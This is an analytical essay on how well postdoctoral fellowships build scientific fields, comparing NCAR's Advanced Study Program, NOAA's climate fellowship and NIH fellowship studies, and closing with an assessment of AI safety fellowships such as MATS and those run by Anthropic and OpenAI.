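In the 2014 article, ASP's director, Chris Davis, claimed that departing postdocs form "an important part of the web connecting NCAR and universities". If about half of some 600 former fellows are in academia, there are roughly 300 of them, or a little more than two for each UCAR member. They are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If half of the 300 worked in the 20 largest departments, each of those would have seven or eight, and the other 109 would average fewer than one and a half. Some alumni have also retired or work abroad.

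A former fellow on a university's staff is only a possible connection, since she may never speak to anyone in Boulder again. North is the best evidence here of a lasting tie. In 1981 he published a review of energy-balance models with Robert Cahalan and James Coakley, one of the two scientists whose draft had given him his problem. North also served on UCAR's board of trustees from 1990 to 1994. Coakley, also a physicist by training, became a professor at Oregon State University, according to the university's *James Coakley*. So two people who met in Boulder in 1974 later linked two universities.

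The anniversary article is weaker evidence. Hayden speaks of "enduring connections between NCAR and its ASP postdocs", but she works at NCAR, so her own case doesn't link it to a university. Schumacher's university is in Fort Collins, about an hour's drive from Boulder, so its scientists would probably know NCAR's anyway. Martinez went from that university to NCAR, but an adviser there might have sent students to Boulder even if no former fellow had been on the faculty.

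ASP's postdocs are also only one part of the web. In the summer of 1964, Jule Charney and Edward Lorenz of MIT and Yale Mintz of the University of California, Los Angeles, came to Boulder to work with NCAR's staff, one participant recalls on the NCAR archives' website. They wanted to know how far ahead anyone could forecast individual weather systems, even with perfect initial measurements. Since 1998, the Thompson Lectures have brought prominent scientists to advise the fellows, including the MIT atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, has a desk at the center, according to Colorado Public Radio. Davis is surely right that postdocs are part of the web, but whether they are an important part depends on how many ties they add to those NCAR would have had anyway through its computers, models and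 visitors.

Publication records could settle much of this. A researcher would collect the papers of everyone on the ASP roster and count those with a co-author at NCAR, starting perhaps three years after each fellow left, because papers from the fellowship often appear late. The comparison group would be scientists who finished doctorates in the same years and departments, with similar numbers of early papers. The two groups would also have to be matched on earlier papers with NCAR authors, or the fellowship would get credit for ties that fellows already had when they applied.

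Large collaborations can dominate a count of co-author pairs. A paper from 2000 on North's rainfall satellite had nearly thirty authors and so roughly 400 pairs, most of whom may hardly have known each other. The 1981 review had three authors and three pairs. One solution is to weight each pair on a paper with *n* authors by 1/(*n* − 1), so that a pair on a three-person paper counts for half and a pair on a thirty-person paper for about a thirtieth.

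The researcher would also have to classify fellows by field carefully. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Christopher Stephen Bretherton* lists a scientist whose 1985 MIT doctorate, under the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel, was about moist convection, the process that produces thunderstorms. Using that database to find mathematicians who had changed fields would also pick up people who had studied the atmosphere all along.

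ASP's two-year limit allows a stricter test of whether fellows form ties with one another. Fellows who started in October 2020 would normally have left by October 2022, so they overlapped with the group that started in 2021 and just missed the group that started in 2022. NCAR chose all three groups in much the same way. If each group has ten fellows, the first group forms 100 possible pairs with each of the other two. Suppose six of the overlapping pairs write a paper together within ten years, but only two of the pairs that missed each other do. Being in Boulder at the same time would then account for about four of the six collaborations.

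Scientists who are closer in age may be more likely to work together even if their fellowships did not overlap. The researcher could check this with groups that started three years apart, who also did not overlap. If they wrote papers together as often as the groups two years apart, age would not explain the difference. The researcher would have to leave out fellows who stayed on as staff, as Schneider and Chapman did, because they overlapped with everyone who came later. Since 1964 the program has probably had several thousand pairs of each kind, enough to detect even a modest effect.

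## Comparisons with other programs and rejected applicants

Publication records could show whether fellows who overlapped in Boulder went on to work together. Judging whether those fellows would have done as well on a different kind of fellowship, or without one, would also require comparing them with people in another program or with rejected applicants.

### A fellowship without a center

The climate fellowship that UCAR runs for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is set up in nearly the opposite way to ASP. It began in 1991 and sends each fellow to a host scientist at a university or government laboratory around the country. Hosts have to apply too, and by 1993 the program had a roster of 86, 35 of them at NOAA laboratories. A committee of scientists, mostly from universities, picks the fellows.

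UCAR's *History and Progress Report NOAA Climate & Global Change Postdoctoral Fellowship Program* covers the first 26 classes. These years show the range:

| Year | Applications | Appointments | Share appointed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1991 | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 1992 | 106 | 6 | 6% |
| 2002 | 45 | 7 | 16% |
| 2006 | 118 | 10 | 8% |
| 2014 | 148 | 8 | 5% |
| 2016 | 125 | 8 | 6% |

By 2016 the committee had made about 217 appointments, a little over eight a year, which is close to ASP's rate. Excluding 2012, for which the report gives no application count, 2,207 applications led to 207 appointments, or about 9 percent. The number of applicants more than tripled between 2002 and 2014 while the number of places barely changed, so some of the people chosen in 2002 would probably have been rejected in 2014. A comparison of the two classes' careers would have to allow for that.

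The program spreads its fellows across many institutions. The eight fellows in 2016 went to eight institutions in all, with two at the University of Washington and one splitting her time between two places. All of them left the university where they had earned their doctorates. Of the 217 fellows, ten spent all or part of the fellowship at NCAR.

Because the fellows live far apart, UCAR gathers them every two years for a summer institute in the Colorado mountains. The first, in June 1994, lasted five days and had 40 participants. Its aims were to build a sense of community between new and senior researchers and to discuss the direction of climate science and its bearing on public policy. The 2016 institute brought together 15 current fellows (including some from a smaller related program), 8 former fellows, and 9 senior scientists, sponsors and organizers. UCAR also holds a lunch for past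 and present fellows at the American Geophysical Union's annual meeting. Between 50 and 65 attended in each of the four years for which the report gives a figure.

A NOAA fellow therefore spends about a week, plus a lunch or two, with the other fellows over two years, while an ASP fellow meets the rest of the group every two weeks. But a NOAA fellow gets to know a whole university department, and may connect it with the one she came from.

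### What became of the NOAA fellows

UCAR doesn't report how many former fellows stayed in research, but its lists show that at least fifteen later hosted new fellows. Of the eight fellows appointed in 2016, three had hosts who were former fellows: Cecilia Bitz and Dargan Frierson at the University of Washington and Eric Maloney at Colorado State. Former fellows first joined the selection committee in 2005, and by 2016 they held three of its six seats. Others, including the climate modeler Gavin Schmidt in 2008, led summer institutes.

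So the fellowship has produced people who stayed, became senior and kept in touch, though the fifteen hosts are only the visible successes. It may also have become a little inbred, since former fellows now choose and host their successors.

In 1998 James Randerson turned down the fellowship, and an alternate, Ke Chen, took his place. In 2011 Dr. James T. Randerson of the University of California, Irvine, hosted a fellow. Assuming he is the same man, someone the committee picked became established enough to host one of the program's fellows without having taken the fellowship himself. If many of the people it picked would have succeeded anyway, a high success rate among fellows would be weak evidence that the fellowship helped. One case is not enough to estimate how many would have.

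The two programs probably cost about the same per fellow. An ASP fellow costs about $195,500 at 2026 rates, without health insurance or the office's salaries. The other program budgeted about $22.6 million for 102 appointments from 2006 to 2016, or roughly $222,000 per fellow, including part of the cost of the summer institutes. That figure would be higher after a decade or more of inflation. Scattering the fellows doesn't seem to save much, because most of the money goes on paying them wherever they are.

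### Centers, single laboratories and networks

Lowman, DeSiervo and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative consortia can boost postdoctoral workforce development*, distinguish three ways to train postdocs. Traditionally, a postdoc joins a single laboratory, often to work on an already funded project. The training is specialized and can be lonely. A scientific center gathers postdocs in one place and can make them more productive, but it needs large and steady funding. Lowman and colleagues favor a consortium, in which professors at several institutions share a broad theme and a group of postdocs but not a building.

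They belong to a group that connects three universities and works on computer models for the life sciences. A $6 million NSF grant paid for it. In three years it included 8 faculty members and 25 postdocs, some working remotely. The group had budgeted for 12 postdocs but hired 24, because so many left for permanent jobs. The members see the departures as a sign of success, though they admit that constant hiring was a strain and that shared projects kept losing their leaders.

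The departures may well have been a sign of success, but they also fit a good job market for people who can program, in which the same postdocs would have left an ordinary laboratory just as quickly. Lowman and colleagues are arguing for their own model, and they give no figures on similar postdocs elsewhere.

ASP follows the center model, and the NOAA fellowship is somewhere between a traditional postdoc and a consortium. Suppose someone traced both sets of fellows and found that 70 percent of NOAA's and 50 percent of ASP's worked at universities. The programs' designs could explain the difference, since NOAA fellows mostly spend two years in university departments and meet the people who hire there. But selection could also explain it, because a committee made up largely of professors may prefer candidates who want to be professors, and such candidates may prefer to apply to a program that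 sends them to universities. The fellows' fields also differ, since NOAA's classes include fire ecologists, specialists in ancient corals and a few social scientists, who face different job markets from people who model storms.

Two narrower comparisons would be fairer. One would use people who applied to both programs in the same year, who should be common enough because both programs recruit from the same graduate schools. The other would compare ASP's fellows with the ten NOAA fellows who came to NCAR. The NOAA fellows had the same computers and colleagues but belonged to a different program, so a difference in their careers would point to what ASP itself adds, such as its reviews and committees. However, ten people are far too few to reveal such a difference.

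### Applicants on either side of the funding line

The most convincing way to separate a fellowship's effect from the selection effect is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. The best studies of this kind are about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its F32 fellowship pays a recent PhD to carry out a proposed project in a mentor's laboratory. NIH received about 1,500 to 2,500 new F32 applications a year around the turn of the century, and it keeps records on both successful and rejected applicants.

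Reviewers score each application, and NIH averages the scores. Until 2009 the scale ran from 100, the best, to 500. If NIH has enough money to fund everyone who scores 180 or better, an applicant with 179 gets a fellowship and one with 181 doesn't. One reviewer's bad mood could easily make that much difference, so the applicants just on either side of 180 should be about equally good on average. If those with the fellowship do clearly better afterwards, the fellowship is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

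Few applicants land exactly at the line, so a researcher also has to use people further away, whose ability does vary with their scores. The usual solution is to fit an equation such as

*Y* = *a* + *τF* + *b*(*s* − *c*) + *dF*(*s* − *c*) + *e*

where *Y* is the outcome, for instance the number of papers in the next five years, *s* is the score and *c* is the funding line. *F* is 1 for people who got the fellowship and 0 for everyone else, and *e* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The terms with *b* and *d* allow *Y* to rise or fall with the score, at a different rate on each side of the line. What remains is *τ*, the sudden jump at the line itself, which is the estimated effect of the fellowship.

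The equation assumes that the funder follows the scores strictly, and funders often don't. Suppose that 80 percent of applicants who just made the cutoff get a fellowship, and so do 20 percent of those who just missed it. Ten years later, 60 percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second are still doing research. Making the cutoff raised the chance of a fellowship by only 60 percentage points, so the three-point gap understates the effect of getting one, which is 3 / 0.6, or five points.

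Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this method to all the applications for NIH postdoctoral training grants from 1980 to 2000. They found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 percent, which implies that a similar person without a fellowship would have published about five papers. An ordinary regression comparing all the winners with all the losers gave about the same answer. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimate comes without a margin of error, and it doesn't show whether the fellowships kept anyone in science who would otherwise have left.

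### A dispute about the method

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, think the method doesn't suit these fellowships. After the reviewers finish, NIH staff reexamine the best applications against the priorities of the institute that would pay, and the institute's director or a deputy makes the final choice. An institute can skip several applicants with excellent scores and fund someone lower on the list who fits its plans. If that happens often, there is no sharp cutoff between funded and rejected applicants to study.

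Instead, they used NIH's records of everyone who applied from 1996 to 2008 to match each kind of fellow with people who had similar scores and recorded characteristics but no fellowship. They looked for NIH awards at least four years after the application. The fellowship raised the probability of a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and the probability of a major independent grant, the kind that funds a researcher's own laboratory, by 2.6 to 4.6 points. These ranges seem to reflect different ways of doing the calculation. They are not confidence intervals, so they don't include the uncertainty due to chance.

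The choice of method matters. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same study, put the two effects at 6.3 to 8.2 points and 4.6 to 6.1 points. Both estimates fell by roughly a third over five years of revision.

Matching can only account for what is in the records. Whether that biases the estimate depends on why NIH staff skip people. If they skip an applicant because her subject is out of favor that year, the decision has little to do with her ability and works almost like a lottery. But if something in the reviewers' comments worried them, the fellows were better than their matches to begin with, and the estimate is too high. Staff presumably do some of both, so I would read the 2023 figures as slightly too high. Still, both studies find a modest positive effect using different methods,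 and it would take a good deal of hidden selection to produce that if the fellowships had no effect.

Neither study establishes why fellowships help. Heggeness and colleagues credit the experience of writing a proposal and leading a project. They also report anecdotally that young scientists believe top institutions prefer candidates who have won elite awards. If an award helps mainly as a signal to employers, a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate without the award, and the field gains nothing. Comparing individual careers can't show whether fellowships work this way or by training people better.

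The size of the estimate also depends on what rejected applicants do instead. Unsuccessful F32 applicants typically look for a postdoc on a mentor's grant or a place on an institutional training grant, or they apply again. Many probably did similar research in similar laboratories, some perhaps in the laboratory they had proposed. So the studies mostly measure the advantage of an individual fellowship over an ordinary postdoc, which could be much smaller than its advantage over no postdoc at all.

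### Smaller programs and weaker comparisons

Smaller programs have also compared their awardees with rejected applicants, but without a sharp funding cutoff or thousands of people. Their results vary, and several show how such a comparison can mislead.

One is a Harvard program for young clinical researchers. According to *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, 47 of 65 awardees (72 percent) later won NIH funding, compared with 105 of 180 rejected applicants (58 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for this 14-point gap runs from about 1 point to 27. For the larger "R" grants, the rates were 45 percent and 36 percent, and the interval for the gap, from about −6 points to 23, includes zero. Awardees published 2.94 papers a year and rejected applicants 2.77, a difference that could easily be chance.

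This comparison left out anyone who was no longer involved in clinical research. That makes sense for measuring how well the program's graduates compete for grants, but if a program is meant to keep people in a field, it excludes the people needed to judge whether the program works. If the award had stopped twenty people from leaving, that would not show up as a benefit in this comparison, and their modest records might even make the award look worse.

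*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* examined Russian state grants in medicine and found that winners' papers and citations rose no more after the competition than those of rejected applicants. Pooling these results with similar ones from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small effect. It disappeared on closer analysis, because the winners had already been publishing more before they applied, and young scientists who publish a lot tend to publish even more as they mature.

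Subtracting each applicant's earlier output doesn't remove the selection effect if their output would have grown by different amounts anyway. Suppose one applicant published two papers a year before the competition and another published one, and both would double their output over the next five years with or without a grant. The first gains two papers a year and the second gains one. If the first received the grant, comparing their gains would wrongly attribute the extra paper a year to the grant.

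ASP could borrow a design from *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award*, which studies an award that helps postdocs become independent. The evaluation divides rejected applicants into those whose applications the reviewers discussed and scored and those whose applications they did not. Neither group received the award, so any difference between their later careers measures how well the reviewers' judgment predicts careers. If it predicts them strongly, the gap between the winners and the rejected applicants who were scored may also partly reflect that judgment rather than the effect of the award.

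The other is a training program in implementation research, the study of how to get proven treatments into everyday use. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* examined the later papers and federal grants of 55 fellows and 47 unsuccessful applicants. The investigators removed names from the abstracts before judging whether each one belonged to the field. ASP would need something close to this method to learn whether a physicist had become an atmospheric scientist, because the method counts only work in the new field, not success in the old one.

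### How much the medical results say about ASP

ASP would struggle to copy the NIH studies, mainly because it is so small. If 90 percent of its fellows and 70 percent of the near-misses stay in the field, a researcher would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a manageable six cohorts of ten. But if 85 percent of the near-misses stay, each group would need about 680 people. ASP has had only about 600 fellows in its history, so a study of the program could miss a real effect as small as the ones NIH found.

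Near-misses are also scarce. NOAA's committee named seven finalists and four alternates every year from 2001 to 2004, and three of the alternates eventually got fellowships. That leaves 13 near-misses against 28 fellows, and collecting 60 at that rate would take more than 18 years. They would still make a good comparison group, because the committee did not separate finalists from alternates very precisely. In 2003 some members complained that they had too many applications to read each one properly, so a tired reader could have decided who was a finalist and who was an alternate. The next year, the chair began giving each application to members who knew the subject.

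ASP may have similar lists in its files. A comparison that left out rejected applicants whom NCAR hired for other jobs would make the fellowship look better than it is.

In the meantime, the NIH results are a reasonable guide to ASP's effect on research careers, because both programs choose recent PhDs with their own proposals and support them for a short time under a more senior scientist. For an ASP fellow with a doctorate in atmospheric science and another good offer, a gain of a few percentage points in the chance of a research career seems about right.

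The NIH studies are a much poorer guide to someone like Gerald North, who came from physics. Nearly all F32 applicants are already in biomedical science, where NIH gives out more than $30 billion a year and a rejected applicant can usually find another laboratory. The studies measure how often a fellowship keeps people in a field, but none measures how often it brings people in from another field, which was NCAR's aim in 1963.

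Most F32 fellows go to the same kinds of university laboratories as everyone else, so the studies don't measure the value of gathering fellows in a center like NCAR.

### Experiments on meeting

Studying whether gathering people produces collaborations involves a separate selection effect, because scientists mostly choose to talk to people they would like to work with anyway. *Engineering serendipity*, a paper about experiments on how scientists share knowledge, points out that published papers make this worse because they record the teams that formed but leave out everyone a scientist met and decided not to work with.

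The remedy is to choose at random who meets. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention to enhance collaboration* tested "Innovation Labs", intensive one-week sessions in which young clinical researchers from different disciplines form teams. It reports that participants liked the sessions and quickly formed teams, and that they later reported submitting more grant proposals than the control group. But it found no evident effect on the researchers' readiness to collaborate or the size of their networks of collaborators, which the sessions were mainly meant to increase.

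I put more weight on the null results. The number of proposals was self-reported, and people who have just spent a week being urged to collaborate may be more likely to remember or mention joint proposals. The participants were also very willing to collaborate at the start, which left little room for improvement. The investigators suspect that a week is long enough to start a team but not to keep it going after the participants go home, and they suggest adding substantial funding for joint work.

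This is discouraging for short gatherings such as the NOAA summer institute. ASP has held them too. In April 2013, ASP and NSF brought about 35 fellows from their programs to Boulder for three days, partly to learn about one another's research. The organizers regarded the workshop as professional development, so they planned no report of results. The NSF award was $6,236, according to Grantome, a website that lists federal grants, or about $180 a fellow. At that price, the workshop would be worth repeating even if it led to only one good collaboration every few years.

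The trial is weaker evidence about the fellowship itself, because fellows work in the same city for two years and meet every two weeks, which is much more contact than the one week in the trial.

NCAR could easily run its own experiment with the summer colloquia. If 60 students applied for 30 places and the organizers thought all 60 were good enough, they could choose by lottery. Each group of 30 would contain 435 possible pairs. If, five years later, twelve pairs of attendees and four pairs from the other group had written a paper together, the colloquium would probably account for about eight of the twelve. The groups would differ only by chance in ability, ambition and subject, so NCAR wouldn't need to match them. One summer would give an unreliable estimate, but five or six would give a fairly good one. The organizers would have to give up choosing among the last few dozen candidates,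 though they may not do that very accurately anyway.

### The cost of one more researcher

Suppose ASP appoints ten fellows and nine of them are still in the field ten years later, compared with seven of the ten applicants who came closest to being chosen. In that case, the fellowship added two researchers to the field. At $195,500 each, the ten fellows cost $1,955,000, or $977,500 per added researcher.

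In general the cost of an added researcher is the cost of a fellow divided by the difference between the two shares that stay. It is very sensitive to the near-misses:

| Near-misses who stay | Researchers added per ten fellows | Cost of each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 | $488,750 |
| 70% | 2 | $977,500 |
| 85% | 0.5 | $3,910,000 |

Nine fellows stay in every row. A program that published only its own success rate would look equally good in all three cases.

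We can't tell from a single cohort which row is right. If the fellowship had no effect and everyone in both groups had an 80 percent chance of staying, chance would still produce a gap of two or more people, in either direction, about 40 percent of the time.

The same calculation can be applied to the NIH fellowship, which cost about $49,000 per award in 2008. If it raised the chance of a major independent grant by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, each additional grant holder cost between about $1.1 million and $1.9 million. If the $49,000 paid for only one year of a two-year fellowship, those figures double. They are in the same range as the invented ASP example with a gap of 5 to 20 points, though winning a major grant is harder than staying in the field.

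All of these figures divide the whole cost of the fellowship among only the researchers it added. The other eight fellows also did two years of research, which somebody would otherwise have had to pay for. A sponsor who would have funded that research anyway should count only the extra cost of funding it through a fellowship, which could cut the cost per added researcher to a small fraction of these figures.

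Comparing fellows with near-misses also leaves out the program's effects on people who never applied. When a strong candidate chooses Boulder over a postdoc at Princeton, Princeton hires someone else, who may have a career in the field as a result. But fellows can displace other candidates later. If universities hire a fixed number of atmospheric scientists, a former fellow who becomes a professor takes a job another candidate would have had, and training him may not have enlarged the field. In the early 1960s, departments were expanding and short of qualified people, so a new fellow probably took a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less able. Many more doctorates now compete for each post, so a fellowship could add fewer people to the field than the comparison with near-misses suggests.

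## AI safety fellowships and what they report

NCAR started its fellowships when atmospheric scientists were scarce. People who run AI safety fellowships also think their field needs more researchers, yet some employers in the field receive hundreds of applications for a single post.

Some AI safety researchers test whether a system will deceive the people supervising it, or study its internal calculations to learn why it behaves as it does. Others work on rules for governments and companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the largest funder of this work is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving. A team there pays for training, conferences and career advice, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

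In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a member of that team argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to enter the field for life probably contributes more than he would have by spending that time on his own work. The argument depends on how easily programs can change people's careers. The main evidence is a 2023 survey in which the team asked people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Of 329 people, 60 percent named a program or organization that the team funded. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

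The open-ended question was a good choice, since people could also name a spouse or their own curiosity. But the team surveyed only people who already worked in the field or seemed likely to. The survey would have missed someone who attended a workshop and went back to a job at a bank, so it can't show how often programs fail.

The team member also describes how Max Nadeau entered the field. Nadeau had decided in high school that advanced AI was coming, but he did not know that people were working on its risks. Contacts he made in college got him invited to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, where someone offered him a job helping to teach a course at Redwood Research, a nonprofit. He had expected to stay in the area for three days but stayed six weeks. The teaching led to an internship, and a contact from the internship later offered him a job at Coefficient Giving. Like Gerald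 North in Boulder, he was already leaning toward the field when he met people who could show him what to do in it.

### MATS

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that runs what is probably the largest of these fellowships, in Berkeley and London. It pairs fellows with volunteer mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits and from government institutes. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, and the summer cohort had about 120 places. If every cohort were that size, MATS would take more fellows in two years than the Advanced Study Program (ASP) has appointed in over sixty.

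MATS's main program is much shorter than ASP's. The autumn 2026 cohort lasts ten weeks, and MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month and provides $8,000 a month for computing. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a length of 12 weeks and a stipend of $1,600 a week, about 39 percent more per month. Over a full year, the new stipend would come to $83,200, almost the same as an ASP fellow's first-year stipend, though MATS also provides housing and weekday meals.

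MATS lets mentors decide how much freedom their fellows have, and the amount varies widely, according to the mentors' descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026*. One pair of mentors, who want to build tests of how well AI systems defend computer networks, assign the project and let the fellow choose the tactics. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, the mentor and fellow choose the project together, based on the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, even to pursue ideas he hasn't thought of, as long as he agrees the project is useful.

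Mentors from Anthropic pitch projects at an opening session, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try out the ideas before they submit their preferences. From the second week they work on an assigned project, and its main mentor makes most of the important decisions.

An ASP applicant has to propose a problem before arriving and then has three months to change it, which would take up an entire MATS program. A ready-made project lets a newcomer start useful work quickly but gives them little practice in deciding what is worth studying. MATS fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps when the work gets stuck. Halfway through, they usually submit a research plan, and at the end they present their results to the other fellows.

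After the program, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with $7,680 for living costs and $8,000 for computing each month. MATS advertises that over 80 percent of fellows receive an extension, but it tells applicants that about 80 percent of those who apply receive one. Unless nearly everyone applies, the advertised figure is too high. A fellow who takes the autumn program and a full year's extension costs about $218,000 in stipends and computing over roughly fourteen months, more than the $195,500 that NCAR spends on an ASP fellow in two years. Just over half of the $218,000 is for computing, which the ASP total doesn't include.

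MATS has become harder to get into. It accepted a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022. For the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent. Language models did the early screening and scoring. Mentors then considered 804 applicants and ranked 189 of them. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waiting list.

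### The companies' fellowships and smaller programs

Anthropic started a fellowship in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Fellows work full time for four months, mainly with models and tools available outside the company, and Anthropic matches them with projects and mentors. It wants each fellow to produce something public, such as a paper.

Applicants need strong Python programming, but not a doctorate, a publication or experience in machine learning. The next cohort should start in January 2027. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from an engineering school, lists five tracks. Three cover safety, security, and economics and policy. The other two are reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and the performance of machine-learning systems. Companies mostly do these two kinds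 of work to make their models better or faster, so some Anthropic fellows may not be AI safety fellows.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers, scheduled to run from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Its priority topics include testing models for safety, overseeing AI agents and preventing serious misuse. Fellows receive mentoring but no access to the company's internal systems.

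OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The program already had dates, mentors and an application form, so OpenAI must have planned it before that day. Still, temporary fellows outside the company can't replace an internal team that can examine its unreleased models.

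OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the stipend, so the figure in the table comes from Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (2026), a news summary.

| | MATS (winter 2027) | Anthropic Fellows (2026) | OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026–27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | About 21 weeks |
| Weekly stipend | $1,600 | $3,850 | $3,850 |
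| Total stipend | $19,200 | About $67,000 | About $81,000 |
| Other support | Housing, travel, weekday meals | About $15,000 a month for computing | About $15,000 a month in computing credits |
| Who shapes the project | Depends on the mentor | Fellow and mentor, through a matching process | Fellow, with a mentor, in areas OpenAI favors |
| Where fellows work | Berkeley or London | Berkeley or London | Berkeley or remotely |
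| Expected result | Research plan and a talk | Public output, such as a paper | Paper, benchmark or dataset |

The two companies pay the equivalent of about $200,000 a year, more than twice ASP's stipend. Someone with a well-paid software job could take one of these fellowships without losing much income, but might give up more than half their salary for three months at MATS.

Constellation, a center in Berkeley, provides the desks for OpenAI's fellows and answers applicants' questions. It also has its own fellows and visiting researchers. GovAI trains people for work on AI policy, and its staff include MATS mentors.

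Longterm Wiki, a reference site, compares several smaller programs. LASR Labs pays fellows £11,000 for 13 weeks in London, ARENA runs a five-week course there, and SPAR offers part-time remote projects lasting three months. The table is machine-generated and lists an outdated length and stipend for Anthropic's fellowship, so its figures for the smaller programs may also be out of date.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

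MATS counts 527 alumni and reports that 80 percent of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. It also credits them with more than 200 publications and more than 30 new organizations or projects, and says that a tenth have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active.

Earlier in 2026, MATS gave the same 80 percent figure for all alumni. Counting only those who graduated before 2025 is better, because later fellows may still be on the extension, with MATS paying for their AI safety work. The earlier graduates have also had at least a year and a half to find jobs. But MATS doesn't define work in AI safety alongside the figure, or explain how it traced the alumni. The figure could depend heavily on whether MATS counts a graduate student who writes an occasional paper on the subject, or an engineer on a company's security team.

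The most detailed figures come from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, which MATS analyzed in 2026. There were 123 respondents, from every cohort up to then. MATS had about 446 alumni a few months later, so the respondents were roughly 28 percent of the total. Alumni chose whether to take part, and the analysis itself warns that the results favor engaged and successful people. MATS could match 106 of them to application records for the fourth cohort or later:

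| Latest cohort | Respondents | Any publication since | Paper at a leading conference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 85% | 50% |
| 6 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| 7 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| 8 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The eighth cohort had only just finished, so its figures are probably low because papers take time to write and publish. The other cohorts' figures also differ partly because the earlier ones have had longer to publish.

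The survey's figures on employers are unusable. The results table implies that about 95 percent of the 106 worked at an AI safety organization and about 81 percent at a leading AI company. A company's safety researcher might count in both groups, but not nearly that many people could. The first figure is between 50 and 80 percent or more in the accompanying text, depending on the cohort. MATS probably made a mistake in coding the answers. Until someone corrects it, the survey can't show how the alumni divide among companies, nonprofits, governments and universities, which is what a funder would most want to know.

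MATS also asked alumni how the program had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common answer, and the analysis's conclusion that alumni named them less often than connections and credentials is true only if the other three categories are combined. But a résumé and a reference mainly help a person compete for a job, so, as with the NIH fellowships, some of the benefit to alumni may not bring more people into the field.

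In an earlier survey, 78 percent of alumni thought that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many chose each word. Ten percent thought that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. MATS's staff regard speed as their main purpose because they expect very powerful AI within years. They would count the program as a success if it helped people start sooner, even if those people would have entered the field anyway.

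### Evaluations by funders and outsiders

According to MATS's staff, Coefficient Giving has made several detailed evaluations of the program but hasn't published them. A funder has good reasons to keep a frank assessment private, but then nobody else can check it, and applicants and smaller donors can't use it. Because a funder mainly wants to know which available grant is best, it could reasonably support MATS without a good estimate of what the fellows would have done otherwise.

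Smaller programs have published more in some respects. AI Safety Camp commissioned an independent analysis, partly because it was having trouble raising money. ML4Good, which runs short courses, published an assessment that includes its survey response rate and full cost per outcome. Neither MATS nor ML4Good seems to have published a follow-up of the applicants it rejected.

MATS's review of its own selection process (MATS, 2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. The review's summary puts this at "at most ~25%", though two of the three figures are higher. Scores on a coding test strongly predicted who was admitted but had almost no relation to the mentors' ratings.

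These results understate how well the applications work, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and even a useful score will seem to predict little once weak applicants are excluded. Still, the review suggests that luck helps decide between applicants close to the cutoff, so fellows just above it and rejected applicants just below it may have been much alike. The waiting list for a single cohort had 63 people, compared with 13 near-misses in four years of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's climate fellowship, although some of the 63 may have received a place later.

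Choosing fellows by lottery would give a more convincing answer, but MATS's staff have objected to it. Mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing the people they work with, and a weaker cohort could waste that time. The results would also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time for people who think that only a few years remain. These are fair objections to a lottery, but not to tracing past applicants, which would take a few weeks of work and wouldn't affect admissions.

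### Mentors, jobs or applicants

MATS had 2,203 applicants for about 120 places, so AI safety is plainly not short of people who want to enter the field, though MATS describes it as short of talent. Its staff think good mentors are much scarcer than good fellows. The waiting list supports their view, because mentors had ranked the 63 people on it but there were no places for them.

The figures could also mean that most applicants weren't good enough, since mentors ranked only 189 of the 804 people they considered. But a mentor with one place has little reason to rank twenty people, and those left out may have been capable.

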